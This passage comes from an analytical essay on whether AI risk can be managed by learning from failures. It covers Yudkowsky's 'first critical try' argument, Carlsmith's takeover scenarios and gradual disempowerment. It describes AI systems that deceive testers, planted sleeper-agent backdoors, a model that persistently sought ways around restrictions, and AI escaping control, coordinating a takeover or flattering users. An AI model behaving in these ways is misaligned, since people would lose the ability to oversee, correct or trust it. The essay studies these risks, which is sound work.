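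OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model that could work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the episode supported iterative deployment, but it now stresses limited access, close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model. It also warns that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks.

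Letting only employees use a model is more cautious than learning from a public release, but it loses one of the benefits OpenAI claimed for public release in 2025, which was giving society time to adapt. The company learns from the model's failures, but nobody else can prepare for them or check the lessons unless the company publishes what it learns.

### Christiano on learning from failures people survive

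Paul Christiano made a narrower claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models, which means getting them to act as their developers and users intend. He shares little of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that change will be slow. He thought the world might be unrecognisable within years, or even months, of AI first having a large effect on it.

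He also agreed with Yudkowsky that developers will have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagreed that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Researchers can deliberately produce small versions of the failures they fear, try out remedies, and measure how well they understand what happens inside a model. In his view this lets them use the ordinary methods of research and development, though Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will hold for far more powerful systems.

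In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In some cases, the models learned during that training to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. The researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment does not show that it would develop by accident. But they learned, without waiting for an accident, that a common remedy might fail.

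Christiano didn't claim that developers would act on such findings. Engineers have to fix the design of a bridge that keeps falling down, but a company can build a powerful AI system without solving the problems its experiments revealed. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder for scientists.

### What has to be true for correction to work

The strong form of this view depends on failures coming in a range of sizes, so that people meet small ones before large ones. Whether they do depends partly on how quickly failures become rarer as they get bigger. In the table, a large failure does at least 1,000 times as much harm as the smallest failure worth recording. Each row assumes a different drop in frequency for each tenfold increase in harm, and all rows assume that failures are independent of one another.

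| Each tenfold increase in harm makes a failure | Share of failures that are large | Average number of smaller failures before the first large one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |
| 4 times rarer | 1 in 64 | 63 |
| 2 times rarer | 1 in 8 | 7 |

People have plenty of time to learn in the top row, but in the bottom row they get seven warnings on average and have a one in eight chance of getting none. A few small incidents cannot show which row fits AI, because even in the bottom row there is a 67 per cent chance that the first three failures will all be small. Growing capabilities could also make large failures more common over time. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that people control how much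 power each system gets, which limits the harm a new system can do. That reply is strong for a hospital tool with a single function but weaker for an agent that gains access its developers never intended.

Small failures must also resemble large ones closely enough for people to learn how to prevent the large ones. A system that recognises a test may behave well until it has enough power to get away with behaving badly, and its earlier record would then be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can look for it by examining the inside of a model and by using other AI systems, and that defences outside the model may still work if both methods fail.

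The case of the model that OpenAI suspended in 2026 offers some support to each side. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept looking for a way round it, so experience with the old models was a poor guide to its behaviour. However, the company noticed the change during limited use and could test its remedies against real failures. This only works for behaviour that appears while access is limited, and people who worry about deception fear behaviour that does not appear during that period.

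The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this danger is speculative, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But measuring the asteroid's path did not make a collision more likely. If researchers can learn how dangerous advanced AI is only by building it, the comparison fails. MIRI's case for waiting therefore depends on how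 much researchers can learn from weaker systems.

Finally, society has to keep the power to respond, and the will to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves provide some of the best evidence that this condition isn't met. Their May 2026 essay describes a US federal government badly weakened by procedure and too many vetoes. The government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They reply that governments need to recover the ability to make ordinary policy whatever happens with AI, and that emergency restrictions would not restore it. Their September essay notes the fierce public reaction to that summer's incidents but leaves open whether companies will change their behaviour, which they call a test of their framework. So far they have shown only that people notice the incidents,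 which is one part of the feedback loop.

### AI policy run like interest-rate policy

If these conditions hold, governments should run AI policy much as central banks run interest-rate policy. They would regularly collect figures on AI use and failures, review the rules on a fixed schedule and make small corrections. Following the Brainard principle, companies would give a new model to a few users first and wait for the results before adding more. After a run of harmful incidents, a regulator could tighten testing requirements before anyone had agreed on the cause, as central banks do when inflation rises. Resilience would help society absorb the harm from errors, as a capital buffer helps a bank absorb losses.

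Such a system would need much better data than governments have now. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI, draws on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists never hear about or don't find interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2025 that policymakers watch how quickly people adopt new uses of AI, because very fast adoption could leave regulators too little time to act. Tracking adoption would have given no warning of the failures of summer 2026, which began inside AI companies. Regulators would also need regular reports on models that companies are still testing.

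## The view that the decisive AI error allows no second attempt

Regular small corrections are useful only if people survive each mistake and keep the power to act. Some AI theorists expect one mistake with AI to make both impossible. They agree that companies will learn from many smaller failures beforehand. But they doubt those lessons will be good enough when a company first runs a system that could defeat everyone, and if the lessons fall short, nobody will be able to try again.

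### How the argument developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its future. People learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and reactor accidents by trial and error, because such disasters happened many times and humanity survived them all. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since nobody could learn from the disaster afterwards. He wanted people to anticipate the threats and pay for prevention before any had occurred. Wildavsky had recommended nearly the reverse for dangers that nobody can predict well, which include many of Bostrom's existential risks because they come from technologies that do not exist yet.

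Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not test this on a small scale, so they relied on calculations, and correctly concluded that it would not happen. Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people had to decide based on what they knew then. He also lists a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. If told to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a computer and kill the person who had asked.

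Yudkowsky made the argument specific to AI in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). His third point is that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Such a system might get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to assemble a weapon it had designed, or it might build a smarter successor on computers it had hacked. Yudkowsky accepted that people could learn a lot from weaker systems first. He also did not think the problem was impossible, and he expected that researchers with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He thought they could build a safe superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

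He would have accepted a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought existing methods could not achieve even that. He saw the need to succeed on the first critical try and the shortage of time as separate problems, and thought either alone would threaten humanity. Time is short because if one company holds back, others will soon be able to build the same system, so developers face a deadline they do not control.

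Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a review in Lawfare, no existing AI system worries them. They spend little time predicting when superintelligence will arrive, but they are confident that it would bring disaster and want to suspend all efforts to make machines think. Because the systems they fear don't exist yet, they would expect today's AI to have a good safety record, so such a record is not in itself evidence against their view.

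In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He thought critics had spent years answering a claim he had never made, and he tried to restate his actual claim using examples of failures from space travel and war.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the argument has four steps:

1. At some point an AI system, or several together, could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
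2. People can safely test their methods of control only before that point, on systems that could not succeed.
3. The methods must then work on systems that differ from the tested ones in the respect that matters most, which is that they could succeed.
4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct them.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with money. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, because a thief waiting for a better opportunity would repay the ten dollars just as an honest borrower would. A larger test loan doesn't help much if the thief can tell it is a test.

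A member of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made the same point in a comment on the post. Rockets and cars cannot detect when they are being tested, so engineers can use a dummy of the right weight in place of an astronaut. He asked readers to imagine a space capsule whose software always detects whether real astronauts are on board and uses that information in calculations nobody can inspect. A hundred perfect test flights would then provide little evidence about the first flight with a crew.

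Tests can also mislead without any deception. NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993 after eleven months in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that propellant vapours had slowly leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the craft prepared to fire its engine. Engineers could put the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not recreate eleven months without gravity. They knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less, and he compares them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict what a new one would do.

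The four steps establish that a failure after the critical point would be final, but Yudkowsky needs further reasons to show that it is likely. In *AGI Ruin* he argued that some problems appear only in more capable systems. One is that an AI may behave well in order to mislead its developers. If this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of them will first appear in systems that may already be misleading their developers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form, and find a remedy that still works later.

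Yudkowsky acknowledged that "halfway" was a guess made without evidence. If clumsy deception appears long before skilled deception, researchers will have more time to study it than his guess suggests.

### How Viking 1 lost its means of correction

Defenders of trial and error often reply that developers can keep a way of correcting an AI after they release it. Yudkowsky answers with the story of Viking 1, a NASA lander that touched down on Mars in July 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so the engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, when the lander's battery was wearing out, they sent an update to keep it from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive messages, including a fix for the mistake.

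Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent commands to Viking Lander 1 for several months before giving up, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*. They had expected the mission to continue until 1994.

Yudkowsky wrongly describes the antenna as pointing at the orbiter that had carried the lander to Mars. NASA had already switched off that orbiter because it was running out of the gas that kept it in position, according to JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded*. By 1982 the lander was sending its data straight to Earth, according to Green's *Viking 1 shuts down*. The mistake does not affect the lesson. Radio updates had made many errors reversible, but the engineers could not reach the lander itself, so they had no way to fix an error that disabled the update system.

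Only one of the three properties of good feedback was missing. The engineers knew within hours or days that something was wrong, and they could work out which decision had caused it, but they could no longer reverse that decision.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed that a different part of the correction process failed in each of his main examples. The Viking 1 engineers lost the means to act. On Mars Observer, no sensor warned engineers that vapour was building up. In his third example, the fall of France in 1940, the correction was too slow. French commanders had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, and expected German troops to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest beyond its main defences. That would have left time to move French troops into place. The Germans came through faster than the French could respond, and France had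 no chance to apply the lesson in that war.

An AI company can correct a system by retraining it, restricting it or shutting it down. The company could lose these abilities through an ordinary accident, such as an update that disables monitoring, or because the AI has copied itself to computers outside the company's control. Viking 1 offers only limited evidence of how likely such a loss is. Another commenter objected that the fatal error was made on Earth, where more careful checking could have caught it. Engineers might also have prevented the loss by having the lander keep a protected copy of its old software and restore it after a long silence. The case shows that a means of correction can break, but leaves open whether good engineers could have protected it.

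The lander did not stay silent on purpose, but an AI pursuing aims of its own may have a reason to disable whatever would change those aims. Developers would then have to protect the means of correction from the AI as well as from their own mistakes.

### Carlsmith's test of the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined the argument in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He thinks there may well be a critical try, but shows that the phrase also describes many harmless situations. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they would not survive to learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but people don't worry about this because bottled water is almost never poisoned. Avoiding any failure forever requires avoiding it the first time and every time after. Nobody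 can learn from an existential disaster, by definition, so that fact is alarming only when there is reason to think that failure is fairly likely.

Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing. They do it by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew the same kind of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface, so much of the landing was no longer new. Carlsmith thinks the main fear about AI is that this kind of practice won't work, which he insists is a separate claim from the claim that there will be a critical try.

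Success may not even require skill. Suppose a company is unsure whether its AI is only pretending to be aligned. The usual training methods may never produce that kind of pretence, in which case the company will be safe even without a way to prevent it. But going ahead without knowing would still be a frightening gamble.

Carlsmith then asks exactly when a critical try would occur. He uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four ways AI systems could have it.

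| Who could take over | Can people avoid ever reaching this point? | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One system on its own | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single system | That system tries |
| Several systems working together | With more difficulty | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Several systems acting separately within a short period | With more difficulty still | All of them seek power at about the same time |
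| Several systems acting separately over a long period | More easily than over a short period, because people have time to correct each case | All of them seek power before people have recovered control |

Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let a single AI system become powerful enough to take over, which would require power to stay spread out and defences to keep improving. But the obvious way to restrain one superintelligent system is to use others. A company might need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and armies might need AI to face other armies that use it. The restraining systems would then together hold most of the power. If AI development continues unabated, he thinks it likely that some group of systems will eventually be able to take over by working together.

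AI systems might be able to take over as a group but unable to organise it. People might deny them private ways to communicate, or use simpler tools without goals for some defences. These measures would not protect against systems that seek power separately. A war or natural disaster could weaken human institutions and give several AI systems an opportunity at once. One system's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in. If two systems escape within days of each other, people may be overwhelmed, but if the escapes are six months apart, people might regain full control before the second.

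Carlsmith's analysis weakens the first step of the argument for a single AI system but leaves it fairly strong for groups of systems. Groups are also harder to test. A company can test its own model thoroughly and still learn little about how that model would behave alongside other companies' models during a crisis. There would also be no clear moment to stop testing and prepare for a real takeover attempt, because the chance of success may rise gradually from one generation of AI to the next. People may pass the critical point without knowing it.

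Yudkowsky rejects the idea that superintelligent systems would keep one another in check. He expects them to make a bargain that suits them all and leaves humans out. He adds that if people relied on these checks and they failed, there would be no second chance. He is right about that, but the same is true of every plan, good or bad, so his objection to this one depends on how likely such a bargain is.

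Some commenters asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would face the same difficulty, since it too would be attempting something new without practice. Germany's attack through the Ardennes was also a first attempt, and it worked. A first attempt can succeed in a contest because each side only has to make fewer serious mistakes than the other. But one commenter doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones for good, so AI systems might get several chances, while humans would get no second chance after losing.

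### Learning anything and learning enough

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, collected four remarks under the 2026 post that he thought it answered. They came from Carlsmith, Christiano, Sam Marks of Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of often confusing the need to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that earlier experiments teach nothing. Marks had written that talk of a critical try downplays the importance of trial and error. Habryka thought all four had, to different degrees, attacked a position Yudkowsky did not hold.

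Everyone agrees that experiments on weaker AI systems teach people something, but Yudkowsky asks whether they teach enough. One of his defenders compared this to a painter asking whether she will sell enough pictures to pay this month's rent. Telling her that selling pictures brings in money does not answer her question.

Others thought the critics had read him fairly. The critics' remarks were about *AGI Ruin* and the debate around it, and could not have been a reply to a post written years later. *AGI Ruin* allows that people can gather information from weaker systems, but is very pessimistic about how useful that information will be. One commenter scored Christiano's remark as 25 per cent misrepresentation and the other three as none.

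Yudkowsky has the better case on the wording, because he never wrote that experiments teach nothing. But the critics are right that the existence of a critical try doesn't imply that earlier lessons will be too weak, and the 2026 post relies mostly on analogies to argue that they will be.

The exchange was more useful when commenters considered "first" and "critical" separately. One of them defined a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent further attempts. If there is time to send two missions to an asteroid heading for Earth, the first is not critical. A shield close to Earth would be critical, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid hit it. A try is more of a "first" the more it differs from everything people have done before. Carrying new astronauts in a type of capsule that has already made the trip ten times is critical for the astronauts but hardly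 a first.

The four critics can all accept that there will be a critical try and still hold that it will be less unprecedented than Yudkowsky thinks. Habryka was confident that they all accepted that there would be one for superintelligence.

Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. But he expects work with weaker AI systems to change that chance substantially. This work includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences, and getting the weaker systems to do useful research. How much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He complained that Yudkowsky often explains how such work could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to succeed.

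### How well lessons carry over

The disagreement is therefore about quantities. Suppose that n separate problems would each be fatal at the critical point, and that work on weaker systems has the same chance, t, of solving each one in a way that still holds for stronger systems. The chance of having solved them all is then tⁿ.

| Chance that each solution carries over | 1 problem | 5 problems | 20 problems |
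|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95 per cent | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99 per cent | 99% | 95% | 82% |

With 20 problems, raising the chance of solving each one from 80 to 95 per cent raises the chance of solving them all from 1 to 36 per cent. The work would be enormously valuable, as Marks believes, but failure would still be more likely than success, as Yudkowsky believes. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the problems as independent and any unsolved one as fatal. A remedy that deals with several problems at once would improve the odds, as would monitoring that catches a failure in time.

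Lessons from smaller or earlier trials of other technologies only sometimes carry over. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which the bomb's designers expected to release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but under the conditions inside the explosion it contributed a great deal. Physicists had also relied on calculation in 1945, when they correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite. The 1954 mistake was survivable, so they could correct their theory.

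In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, a former aerospace engineer wrote that until about 2009, roughly half of cubesats, very small satellites that universities often build, never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The share later dropped to around 20 per cent. He credits much of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of the same design, and to parts that had already worked on earlier flights. Lessons carry over well when a new device is made largely of old parts. But an AI developer often changes several things between one model and the next, including the training process, and tests the combination only briefly at small scale.

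Experience can also be worse than none. The French army learned from the First World War that strong forts stop attacks, and this made it more confident in preparing for the wrong kind of war.

Researchers could measure some of this for AI without approaching the critical point. They could develop a safety method on one generation of models, predict in writing how often it will fail on the next, and then check. A long series of accurate predictions across large jumps in capability would support Marks, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky. OpenAI had one such surprise in 2026, when its tests missed how persistently a new model looked for ways around restrictions. Even a perfect series of predictions would end below the critical point, so it could not rule out a change there. The exercise would still show whether people can predict the effects of greater capability, which nobody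 can currently assume.

Researchers can catch and study real cases of deception if models attempt it while they are still bad at it, as Marks suggested they might. But if deception is already skilled when it first appears, researchers can learn nothing from finding no cases. In studies such as *Sleeper Agents*, researchers plant the bad behaviour themselves, so they can measure how well their methods find it, though planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that develops naturally.

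The evidence would be most informative if researchers could tell whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested. They might do this by finding the internal signals that correspond to this belief and suppressing them during a test. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the thief in Yudkowsky's example has lost his main advantage. The AI Futures Project member places much of his remaining hope in such methods because they could reveal a problem before it is too late. He also suggests making a failure less harmful through layers of monitoring and even payments that give AI systems a reason to cooperate.

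Another commenter expects most of the benefit to come from AI systems that take over safety research from humans. This makes the critical try harder to identify. It could be the moment when those systems could first defeat humans by conspiring, the whole handover of research, or the superintelligence they later build. Testing whether an AI does honest and competent research differs from testing whether it will attack, and people may struggle to check research they could not have done themselves.

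The AI Futures Project member estimates that developers would have about two chances in three if they had to succeed only once and their only handicap was the usual over-optimism about their own projects. But he expects that they will have to succeed several times, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. At those odds, they would be more likely than not to fail at least once in two tries. Secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and competition between companies raise his estimate of failure to 80 or 90 per cent if the companies keep racing. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that the need to succeed first time accounts for only part of his pessimism.

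Competition worries him most. His group has run war games in which people play the heads of AI companies. In several, the fictional AI systems warned that they could not reliably align their successors and asked for a pause or at least a slowdown. The players in charge refused because they feared that a rival company or China would overtake them. These games are weak evidence about what real executives would do, because the people who wrote and ran them already expected a race. If executives did act like the players, a test that correctly predicted disaster would not prevent it.

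## The view that AI's harm would build slowly and without a clear signal

Competition could also cause people to lose control without any AI attempting a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people may gradually hand over work and decisions to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer influence the institutions they depend on. They assume only that companies, governments and individuals follow their usual incentives, whereas Carlsmith's case of AI systems acting separately over a long period still requires those systems to seek power.

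If this view is right, AI resembles diet more than interest rates or an explosion. Arteries narrow for decades before a heart attack, and no single meal is to blame. But dietary authorities can at least count heart attacks, whereas people could lose control of their society without any single event showing that it had happened.

Kulveit and colleagues think that the economy, culture and governments currently serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences, so they cannot neglect people completely. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Both people's influence and the institutions' dependence on them would weaken if AI could do nearly everything people do at lower cost.

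### How people would lose influence

People have money mainly because their work is useful, and firms make what people want because people can pay for it. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay has stayed at about 60 per cent of it for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to more complex ones. An AI that could do almost any mental task would leave workers few tasks to move to. Firms would also hand over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers to AI, because waiting for human approval would make them slower than their rivals. People might stay rich through investments or state payments while a growing share of economic activity served purposes they had not chosen. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

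Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating ideas as competing to spread from person to person. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with their community, which limits the damage. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, because an idea could then spread even if it harmed its human followers. A small early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and users have since got other companies' models to behave similarly with a few lines of text.

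Governments depend on people for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. States that live off oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police and army would be in a similar position. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI to draft and explain laws. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a government's financial independence from its citizens.

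Relying on one of these systems for protection from the others could create new risks. If AI took people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. A government that shielded people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they could read. Companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues show that harm could spread through these links from one system to another, but not that it must. Citizens who still had money and a free press could use the same links to defend their government.

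### Why reversible steps could add up to an irreversible loss

A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers can take the job back next year. But it may lose customers if its competitors keep using AI, and a country that acted alone would face the same problem. People also stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, so the experts needed for a reversal may no longer exist. In Verbruggen's terms, the revoking cost rises with time. Finally, citizens would need political and economic power to force a reversal, and they would have been losing that power.

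*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, offers a way to describe the point of no return in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups able to settle a question if all their members agree. Suppose a board of seven decides by majority, so that any four members can settle a question, and the board replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time.

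| AI members | Groups of four made up only of humans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

The humans can outvote the AI members and restore a human board until the fourth replacement, after which they need an AI member's consent. The fourth replacement looks like the first three, and the board may make excellent decisions throughout, so anyone judging it by results would get no warning. Counting the all-human coalitions that could still win a vote would provide one, but few real institutions divide power as neatly as seats on a board.

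*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet these conditions. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect that reversal would become difficult, but much less evidence that it would become impossible.

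### Why the harm would be hard to see

Researchers have no widely accepted measure of human influence, as Moon and Boudreaux acknowledge. Nutrition researchers at least agree on what counts as a heart attack, even though they struggle to measure what people eat.

Researchers also have no comparison group that is unexposed to AI. Someone who refuses to use AI still looks for work, reads the news and votes in a society that uses it. The low-fat trial, by contrast, had a comparison group who ate as usual. Countries that adopt AI slowly might provide a partial comparison, though they would differ in other ways and still trade with the rest of the world.

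The benefits of AI may come before the harm. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. A finance minister watching wages would see them improve in the early years, much as people can enjoy an unhealthy diet for decades before it makes them ill.

AI's effects would also be hard to separate from those of other causes acting at the same time. Workers' share of national income, for example, could fall because of AI, foreign trade, weaker unions or less competition between firms. The low-fat trial had a smaller version of this problem because it changed several parts of the diet at once.

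People who get their news and advice from AI may also depend on it to recognise the harm it does. This difficulty has no close counterpart in diet, where a heart attack is obvious to the person having it. Armed forces could have the same trouble. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders may not detect subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

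### Attempts to measure it

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much AI spends unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much popular content people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security. Moon and Boudreaux would track who belongs to the decisive coalitions and have organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making.

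So far, researchers have mostly measured effects on individuals. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others work for Anthropic. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that the chatbot would distort the user's view of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values.

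Severe risk of a distorted view of reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. That would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The team found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

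They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over that period, particularly from around June 2025. They could not tell whether the chatbot had changed or different people were leaving ratings. Users approved of the risky conversations more often than of conversations in general, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average when users had acted against their values, often because they regretted it. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore miss much of the harm.

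These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow users over time. Their explanation of how harm to individuals leads to the larger harm is only a hypothesis. They expect that, before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone. If AI has distorted what the people in those teams believe or value, more and more important work will reflect values that people do not really hold.

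Other evidence concerns skills. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) connects lost skill to lost human agency, and cites a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After several months of routinely using AI to spot growths, doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in about 22 per cent of patients when working without it, down from 28 per cent before they began using it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants, which give stronger evidence of cause. AI help improved participants' results on tasks such as mathematics and reading, but they then did worse without it and were more likely to give up.

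People can lose a skill without losing influence, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A lost skill matters more to Kulveit and colleagues' argument if people would need it to check or reverse an AI's decisions. The colonoscopy study was possible because doctors already recorded what they found and still did some procedures without AI. An institution that did all its work with AI could not check for lost skills this way.

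### Would people notice and resist?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that a slow harm leaves time to understand the problem and respond with the help of powerful AI, so it might be better to leave most of the work until later. Truthful AI advisers would warn political leaders and heads of AI companies, who are few enough to reach an agreement. These leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke the agreement.

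Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who resist in one domain face pressure from other domains and will lose ground to those who give in. Leaders may also disagree about how to share the gains from cooperation, or accept a deal that keeps them powerful for their lifetimes. Defenders of the argument cite the British monarch, who has almost no say in a government that still acts in the monarch's name. But kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the example is poor evidence that power can be lost unnoticed.

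The objection is correct that time helps, but only if people use it. Peanut allergy rates rose for years before researchers began the decisive trial. Time also doesn't help if people pass the point of no return without knowing it.

### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

The same critic thinks the most convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Mild misalignment might not last, because millions of AI systems would be working to fix it.

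Defenders answer that this depends on what "aligned" means, since an AI could do what its developer wants and still serve a ministry or company at the public's expense. Income from capital is also less secure than it sounds, because people in a fully automated economy couldn't fall back on work if they lost their savings, as they can today, and would depend on the state to protect their property. The critic also describes a more plausible route to harm, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. The approval ratings that Sharma and colleagues found give this a little support.

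The critic has the better argument against the claim that all humans would lose power, since it is hard to see why the last few powerful people would give up control of obedient machines. But whether power passed to AI or to a small elite matters less for everyone else, because most people would have lost the means to correct a mistake in either case.

### Telling disempowerment from ordinary change

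Most of the proposed indicators could also change for harmless reasons. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if AI wrote everyone's code, programmers would not necessarily have less control, and many people would welcome the extra output. Laws can become more complex without AI, and workers' share of income can fall for the reasons already given. If an office tried to work without AI and failed, that would be weak evidence of disempowerment, since most offices would also stop without electricity.

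The post suggests adding interviews with users to the adoption figures, and secretly sending human overseers decisions they ought to reject. If the overseers approve these decisions anyway, their oversight is a formality, whatever is happening in the wider economy. A reply notes that these tests would mainly catch the kinds of failure that testers expect. They would also miss cases in which an overseer spots the problem but the organisation responds slowly, or does nothing for fear of legal liability.

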